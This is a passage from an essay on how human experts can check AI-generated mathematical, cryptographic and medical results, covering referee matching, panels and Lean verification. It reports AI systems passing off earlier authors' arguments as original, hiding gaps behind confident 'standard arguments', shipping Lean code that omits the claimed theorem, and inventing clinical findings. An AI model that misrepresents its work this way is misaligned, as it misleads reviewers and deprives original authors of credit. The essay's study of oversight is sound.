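| Discrete probability | An unproved claim, slightly stronger than a known conjecture, presented as established | Knowledge of what is still unproved |
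| Matroid theory | A claim cited as known that nobody has published | Knowledge of the literature |
| Stochastic equations | A cited result that holds almost everywhere, used as if it held everywhere | Precise knowledge of the cited result |

The last of these errors is the hardest to see. The problem was to show that a randomly disturbed system can settle into at most one long-run pattern. The solution relied on a result that covers almost all starting points, but a second pattern could exist entirely among the exceptions. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues thought the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate", though they didn't test this on non-experts.

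The AI solutions also often covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest step only briefly, with a claim that it followed from standard arguments or a citation to a paper that did not contain it. An unmatched reviewer could check the routine steps, find them all correct, and become more confident in a proof whose gap lay in the step they couldn't judge.

The referees usually disagreed about how serious a fault was. One solution in matroid theory relied on a claim that the referees thought was probably true but that would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether this called for rejection or major revisions, and the editors rejected the solution. For a solution in computability theory, one referee asked for minor revisions to the wording and another considered the proof essentially flawless. Three referees recommended major revisions to a third solution, in the theory of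 von Neumann algebras, but one referee placed it on the border of rejection.

That is reassuring about matched referees, although talking to each other may have brought their verdicts closer. But since First Proof chose every referee for their knowledge of the area, its results can't show how many of these errors a mathematician from a neighbouring area would have missed. The unit distance case can't show this either, because nobody recorded how many errors any reviewer would have caught. The First Proof team has published the solutions and the reports, so researchers could measure this by giving each solution to mathematicians from the other nine areas.

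### Correct proofs with missing sources

Some solutions passed the test without giving proper credit. Referees noted missing or wrong references in at least 24 of the 39 solutions, including at least 11 of the 17 that passed.

The worst case was a problem about Möbius strips from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a famous conjecture about how short a paper strip can be and still form one. He designed the new problem as a variation so that nobody could apply the published theorem directly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. One reused his terms and even the letters he used as labels, without citing him. Another cited two much older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking".

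Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the lack of citations was "egregious". In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026), she said that one might call it plagiarism if a human did it. The editors still passed all three solutions, because they had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof because of its citations.

The referees could spot borrowed ideas because they knew the earlier work. In computability theory, they recognised that two solutions used an approach from the work of the mathematician Turetsky without mentioning him. An outsider might have followed every step of those proofs and still thought the approach was original.

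### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

The same problem arose on a larger scale in August 2026, when OpenAI released ten results from a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers subjects from geometry and group theory to quantum computing. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with a computer-checked version of every proof, so the dispute that followed was about credit.

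One result sets a new limit on how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented it as its own in its paper. He accused the company of deliberately and systematically ignoring earlier authors' work.

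Another result shows that some groups, which are algebraic structures, can't be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. He and some colleagues then studied the proof as they would a human's and found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result creative.

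Miller and Fournier-Facio blame slightly different people. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, but criticised the publicity. The company's announcement originally claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, and OpenAI later changed that wording.

OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. This only partly answers Miller, who had complained about credit, not correctness, since a proof can pass every computer check and still present someone else's argument as new.

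OpenAI had made a simpler mistake about novelty the year before. Its vice president for science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the solutions were already on the internet, and he deleted the post (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

### Checking correctness and checking novelty

A proof's correctness depends only on its own reasoning and the results it uses. Anyone who knows the methods can in principle follow it, and a computer can check it once someone has translated it into a formal language. But the proof is new only if it doesn't already appear in anything else mathematicians have written, including papers in fields that describe the same idea in different words.

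Different vocabularies make this hard for AI systems too. In First Proof's problem on discrete probability, the most successful solution relied on a rule about colourings. The referees recognised the rule as a version of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a 1980s question about sums of numbers. The system had not made this connection, so it missed a published result that would have let it prove more. A human reviewer from a different field could easily have missed the connection also.

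The number of subfields matters because each one has its own literature. Suppose a result draws on three subfields, and a reviewer recognises an uncited source 80% of the time in their own subfield and 20% of the time in the other two. If there is one such source, equally likely to come from any of the three, the reviewer will recognise it 40% of the time. If there is one in each subfield, the reviewer will recognise all three only about 3% of the time. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

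One specialist who remembers the right paper can show that an idea is old, but even a large group of reviewers can't be certain that no such paper exists. The people who set a problem may not know of one either. A nearly identical proof for the ninth problem in First Proof's first batch turned out to exist already. While preparing the second batch, the organisers dropped a problem at its author's request because an AI search had found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. So a good search can sometimes make up for gaps in a specialist's knowledge.

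Judging correctness can also take specialist knowledge, at least for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Such proofs rely on published results, and several of the errors that First Proof's referees found were in solutions' claims about those results. A reviewer doesn't need deep knowledge of the subfield when a proof spells out its reasoning, as the unit distance proof mostly did, or when its sources are easy to look up. Otherwise an outsider may accept a false claim about the literature without realizing that it needs checking.

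People miss even some errors that they could catch without knowing the literature. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released papers on 372 problems in October 2026 and withdrew three of them within a day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The three withdrawals reflect only what someone found on the first day, so the share of papers with errors could be higher than three in 722.

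### When a specialist can't follow the proof

Even a reviewer whose specialty matches the result can struggle, as a case from theoretical computer science shows. That field is close to mathematics but has its own specialists. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an open problem he first posted in 2015. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who works in theoretical computer science but not on this kind of problem, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced a proof of more than seven pages in about an hour.

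The researcher found the proof hard to follow, although it was in his own area. It introduced a lot of notation and gave little sense of why the argument worked. He and O'Donnell asked the model to look for faults, partly by testing examples, and it found none. The researcher came to suspect that the proof was correct, but wasn't satisfied with that. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and did so in two pages, with a slightly stronger conclusion.

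O'Donnell could get a proof outside his precise area in an hour. The specialist then spent so long replacing it with a proof he understood that he fell behind on other work. This is only one person's experience, and the specialist acknowledges that he may be bad at reading such proofs. But it suggests that specialists' limited time could restrict checking even when the right specialist is available.

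Checking a result in medicine or biology would probably depend more on specialist knowledge than checking a mathematical proof. A reader can work through a proof from the page, but a claim about a drug also depends on how researchers chose the patients, handled the samples and analysed the data. Each subfield has its own common mistakes in these steps. A reviewer who doesn't know them could follow the whole argument and still not know whether the result is correct.

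## How can checks be arranged when no one expert covers the whole output?

When an AI result needs more kinds of expertise than any one reviewer has, somebody has to decide who reads what. A hypothetical example makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose that an AI system's output has four equal parts, each in a different subfield, and contains one error, which is equally likely to be in any part. A reviewer catches an error in their own subfield with probability 0.8 and an error in another subfield with probability 0.4. One reviewer who reads everything then catches it half the time:

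(1/4 × 0.8) + (3/4 × 0.4) = 0.5

The figures are invented, but their ratio is realistic for at least one kind of work. In Bell and Patel's study, more specialised radiologists found about twice as many important discrepancies as their less specialised colleagues.

### Matching every item to a specialist

The same arithmetic applies to short outputs that each belong to one of the four subfields. For the same amount of reading, reviewers catch half the errors if they take items at random and 80% if they take only items from their own subfield.

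To match items this way, an organiser needs to know the subfield of each item and each reviewer. The organiser can estimate this from keywords or citations, as Boudreau et al. and Li did, or have a language model sort the items. The organiser can also ask the people who set the problems to suggest referees, as First Proof did, which takes more effort but uses knowledge that keywords don't contain.

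All these methods can go wrong if checking an answer requires expertise from outside the question's topic. The unit distance problem belongs to geometry by its keywords, but checking the disproof required knowledge of class field towers. An organiser who assigned reviewers before reading the proof would probably have chosen geometers.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a way to use specialists when nobody knows whose specialty an item belongs to. It works for multiple-choice questions in which each possible answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in their field. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease, which rules out one option.

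A "no" doesn't reveal the right answer, but many of them together show how often an AI model is right. If there are *K* options and the model avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases, then

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If a specialist rules out one of four options and a model avoids that option 95% of the time, the model's estimated accuracy is 85%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so picking it 5% of the time implies a total error rate of 15%.

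This estimate needs more judgments to be as precise as one from fully labelled questions. At 85% accuracy, it needs about 3.4 times as many items with four options and about 10 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and also used the estimates to improve AI agents.

Specialists' mistakes distort the result more here than in ordinary grading. With four options, a mistake that shifts *q* by one percentage point shifts the estimate by three. We can also expect mistakes, because doctors tend to favour diagnoses from their own specialty, and a cardiologist who does so will say "yes" too often. The method also can't be used on a proof or a treatment plan, which has no fixed list of answers to divide among specialists.

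### Sending only the hard items to specialists

Often there aren't enough specialists to read everything. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* that 27 US states have no centre of excellence for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death in young adults. Experts reading outside their subspecialty seem to do nearly as well as specialists on many routine cases, so an organiser could save the specialists for the other cases.

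Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI answers are hard and contain 30 errors, while the other 900 are routine and contain 40. Suppose also that unmatched reviewers catch 70% of the errors in routine answers and 40% of those in hard ones, while specialists catch 80% of both.

| Answers that specialists read | Specialist readings | Errors caught, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| All the hard ones | 100 | 52 |
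| Half the hard ones | 50 | 46 |
| All | 1,000 | 56 |

Sending only the hard answers to specialists gives three-quarters of the possible improvement and takes a tenth of the specialist time needed to check every answer. But if reviewers working outside their subspecialty recognise only half of the hard answers, that gain is halved. The real loss could be greater, because reviewers are most likely to keep the hard cases that look familiar, which are the ones they are most likely to get wrong.

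A fixed rule, such as sending every suspected soft-tissue tumour to a musculoskeletal radiologist, depends less on reviewers knowing their own limits. But somebody still has to suspect a tumour, and the radiologist who thought the lump on a woman's shin was a collection of blood would not have triggered the rule. The organiser can estimate how often this happens by also sending specialists a random sample of the items judged routine.

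### Splitting one output among specialists

In the four-part example, each part could go to a specialist in its subfield. Together, the four specialists would read no more than one person checking all four parts, and they would catch the error 80% of the time instead of 50%.

However, if each expert checks only one part, nobody checks how the parts fit together. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a mistake that AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google, made when comparing two scans. An MRI scan and an ultrasound scan gave different figures for how strongly a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one of them must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the scans. A specialist in each type of scan could have confirmed their own figure without discovering AMIE's mistake.

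Mathematical proofs can fail in the same way. One solution that First Proof's referees rejected used a theorem that holds for almost all starting points as if it held for all of them. Two experts could have missed this error if one checked only the theorem, which is correct, and the other checked only the rest of the argument and took the theorem on trust.

Suppose that specialists who read only their own parts catch 80% of the errors within those parts, while a single reviewer who reads everything catches 50%. Suppose also that errors in the joins between parts lie outside everyone's field, so that the single reviewer catches 40% of them and the specialists catch none. If *j* is the share of errors that lie in joins, the specialists catch 0.8(1 − *j*) of all errors and the single reviewer catches 0.5(1 − *j*) + 0.4*j*. The specialists catch more errors when *j* is below about 43%.

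The organiser can reduce the problem by asking one of the four specialists to read the other three parts as well. This takes 1.75 times as much reading as having each specialist read only their own part. It raises the chance of catching an error within a part to 86%, and the chance of catching an error in a join between parts from zero to 40%.

### A panel in which everyone reads everything

If all four specialists read the whole output, an error inside a part escapes only if its own specialist and the three others all miss it. If they work independently, they catch it with probability

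1 − (0.2 × 0.6³) ≈ 0.96

The chance of catching an error in a join is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Of these arrangements, only this one catches most errors in joins, but it takes four times as much reading.

| Arrangement | Total reading | Error inside a part | Error in a join |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Four specialists read one part each | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| The same, but one also reads the rest | 1.75 | 86% | 40% |
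| Four specialists all read everything | 4 | 96% | 87% |

The panel's figures depend heavily on the assumption that readers miss errors independently. Outsiders may all miss the same errors, for example because a false step looks like a standard one. Suppose each outsider catches 80% of the errors in one half and none in the other, with the same halves for every outsider. Each outsider's average is still 40%, so the results for a single reader don't change. But the panel now catches only 90% of errors inside parts and 50% of errors in joins, so three extra readers raise the chance of catching a faulty join by only 10 percentage points.

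In the worst case, the outsiders all catch the same errors, and the specialist would have caught those anyway. The panel then catches only 80% of errors inside parts and 40% of errors at joins. If the full reader catches errors independently of the specialists, the split with one full reader does slightly better inside parts and equally well at joins, with less than half the reading.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by relying on each other, as the audit teams Owhoso and colleagues studied may have done when working outside their industry. Asking panel members to write down their objections before they talk would help prevent this, but it wouldn't help them catch errors they all miss because they had the same education. Choosing people from different fields may help catch those errors, and it also makes it less likely that everyone has a stake in the result.

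False alarms add to the work. If each of the four members wrongly objects to 10% of sound outputs, 34% of sound outputs will draw at least one objection. Acting only when at least two members object would cut that to about 5%. But the panel would then catch only 70% of errors inside parts, even if its members judged fully independently, because often no one else objects to the error that one specialist sees. That is worse than having each specialist read a single part. It makes more sense to treat any objection as open until someone answers it, and to give most weight to the member whose field it concerns.

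### How cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's lattice results

A real panel received a result of this kind in November 2026. Anthropic's unreleased Claude models had produced four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use this method because cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

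The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The most prominent paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about highly structured lattices much faster than any earlier method, if the lattices are large enough. Judging what that means requires knowledge of lattices, quantum algorithms, the exact settings of the standards, and how organisations use those standards.

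The algorithm gains its advantage as a setting called the degree grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and add components to increase security. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far out of practical reach.

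A mathematician who only confirmed the theorem would have missed this. In the Number 10 blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo complains that news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption. CIRG instead advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they could support, and to make it easy to replace one encryption method with another.

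It is hard to say how closely the panel resembled the four full readers in the example. Anthropic had shared the results with only "several" of the members, and it isn't clear from the statement who read which parts or whether they worked independently. CIRG lists its members' employers but not their specialities. There is also no count of errors found, so the review shows that such a panel can quickly put a result in context, but not how many mistakes it would catch.

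The cryptographers also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it needs. If those models missed the same shortcuts as Claude, the estimate will be too high. CIRG thinks the attack will probably improve soon, but doesn't know whether that will make the standards easier to break.

The panel could not check everything it considered. Anthropic said it had found no better attacks on lattices that lack the extra structure, and CIRG treated this, together with Anthropic's new theorems about such lattices, as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But the strength of evidence from a failed search depends on how much effort went into it, which outsiders can't see. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much work they put into each.

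Two weeks was enough for a first assessment but not a final one. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) expected it to take weeks or months to work out the consequences for the standards. Few AI results will get that much attention from so many leading specialists, especially when a company releases hundreds at once.

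### What does Lean check, and what does it leave to people?

Unlike most reviewers, the cryptographers could check the proofs by computer, because Anthropic had published formal versions of the papers' results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

In Lean, a proof must spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. The kernel also checks the steps that join one part of a proof to another, so a theorem that covers almost all starting points can't be applied to all of them. If an output is entirely mathematical and written entirely in Lean, the kernel should catch nearly every error of reasoning in the worked example. I say "nearly" because the kernel has had at least one bug that affected its reliability.

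The people who write the Lean version don't need to be matched experts. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a proof by Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, who still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections.

But somebody has to make sure Lean has checked the intended theorem. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The statement may not mean what the reader thinks.

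Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

People would notice this slip when nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally adds a condition that no object can satisfy, the theorem is true but applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

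Lean code can also cover less than readers assume. Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture itself. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without saying that it covered the main results.

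Checking a formal statement usually takes less expertise than checking a proof, because the reviewer only needs to understand the terms in the statement. With a Lean version of the unit distance disproof, a geometer could confirm that the theorem was about points in the plane without knowing any number theory. Formal verification can thus reduce the kinds of expert needed from several to one, plus someone who reads Lean.

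This advantage shrinks when a statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which are exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong list would almost certainly have made the theorem false.

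Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, carries a similar warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used two AI agents to compare Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers behind it. One agent looked for differences and the other challenged its findings. The final theorem was the right one, but some intermediate results were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in the Lean proof or the papers. The Lean proof therefore proves Fermat's Last Theorem but does not verify every paper that the original proof relied on.

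Formal verification used to be too slow for everyday checking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, but only a small fraction of mathematics was available in Lean, so people expected formalizing this proof to take years. AI has made the work much faster. In spring 2026, one project on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, took 10 days and cost about $6,300, and another took 35 days and cost about $15,000. By November, Liehr and colleagues could offer a basic set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Lean's main library. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own results.

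Even running a very large proof still takes a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines when Buzzard tried to check it, and his own computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new, as the dispute over OpenAI's ten results showed, or whether it matters. In the lattice case, the result's value depended on how hard it is to attack real keys, which the cryptographers had to work out separately. And nobody can write a patient's treatment plan as a theorem, so medicine needs other kinds of help.

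### AI help for an unmatched expert

An AI system might give an expert working outside their subspecialty some of the knowledge they lack. O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this with AMIE on the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient. One, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions. A subspecialist then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had AMIE's help.

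| Subspecialists' verdict | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (the rest were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The subspecialists' preference for the assisted assessments is less certain than it looks. Leaving out ties, they preferred the assisted assessment in 50 cases and the unassisted one in 35. Tossing a coin for each of these 85 cases would give a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. O'Sullivan and colleagues report 2%, but they used a test that assumes the two percentages come from separate groups of patients. They used a test suited to paired cases for errors and omissions, so the evidence for those improvements is stronger.

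Most of the benefit was in planning treatment and further tests. The subspecialists saw no clear difference in diagnosis or in decisions about which patients to refer to a specialist centre. General cardiologists therefore can't yet rely on AMIE to help them recognise which cases to refer. The trial also didn't include subspecialists' own assessments of the cases for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between matched and unmatched doctors AMIE closed.

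The cardiologists also had to check AMIE's work, and reported that it had invented something clinically significant in 7 of the 107 cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues find it reassuring that cardiologists usually identified such inventions. But the count includes only inventions that a general cardiologist noticed, so we can't tell from it how many the cardiologists missed.

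In the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, one cardiologist reported significant inventions in 3 of 10 cases, while the other eight together reported them in 4 of 97. The numbers are small, and that cardiologist may have been unlucky or unusually strict, but some of the others may have been less careful. One of those eight reported no inventions or omissions in 14 cases, and said that AMIE had saved more than half the usual time in 13 of them.

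An earlier study found larger benefits, but its design was weaker. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), three general cardiologists assessed 204 patients from the same centre. Two months later they saw AMIE's answers beside their own and could revise their own. Subspecialists judged that the revisions improved 63.7% of the assessments and worsened 3.4%. No group of cardiologists revised their answers without AMIE, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

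In that study the subspecialists also compared AMIE alone with the unaided cardiologists. They preferred AMIE on five of ten criteria and rated the two equally on the rest, yet AMIE made more clinically significant errors. A thorough answer can evidently win a comparison despite a serious mistake, so error counts are better than preferences for judging whether an AI system helps people check.

Experts may also fail to use good advice. The 2026 paper cites a trial in which doctors diagnosed six written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than either group. Apparently, the doctors either couldn't tell when GPT-4 was right or didn't ask it the right questions.

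The cardiology trial allows a rough estimate of what AI help might add in the four-part example. AMIE reduced the share of assessments with significant errors by 46%. If similar help prevented 46% of the misses that a reviewer makes outside their own subfield, the catch rate there would rise from 40% to about 68%. One reviewer reading everything would then catch 71% of errors inside parts, up from 50% but below the 80% that four specialists catch with the same total amount of reading. The reviewer would also catch 68% of faulty joins, while the four specialists would catch none. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model than those now available, so current systems might do better.

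That calculation applies a result about making assessments to checking them, and it assumes that the helper can detect the error. If the helper is the same model that produced the output, it may accept a false step for the same reason it wrote it. Giving the same helper to all four members of a panel could then make their check worse, because a confident explanation of the false step might persuade a reviewer who would otherwise have objected.
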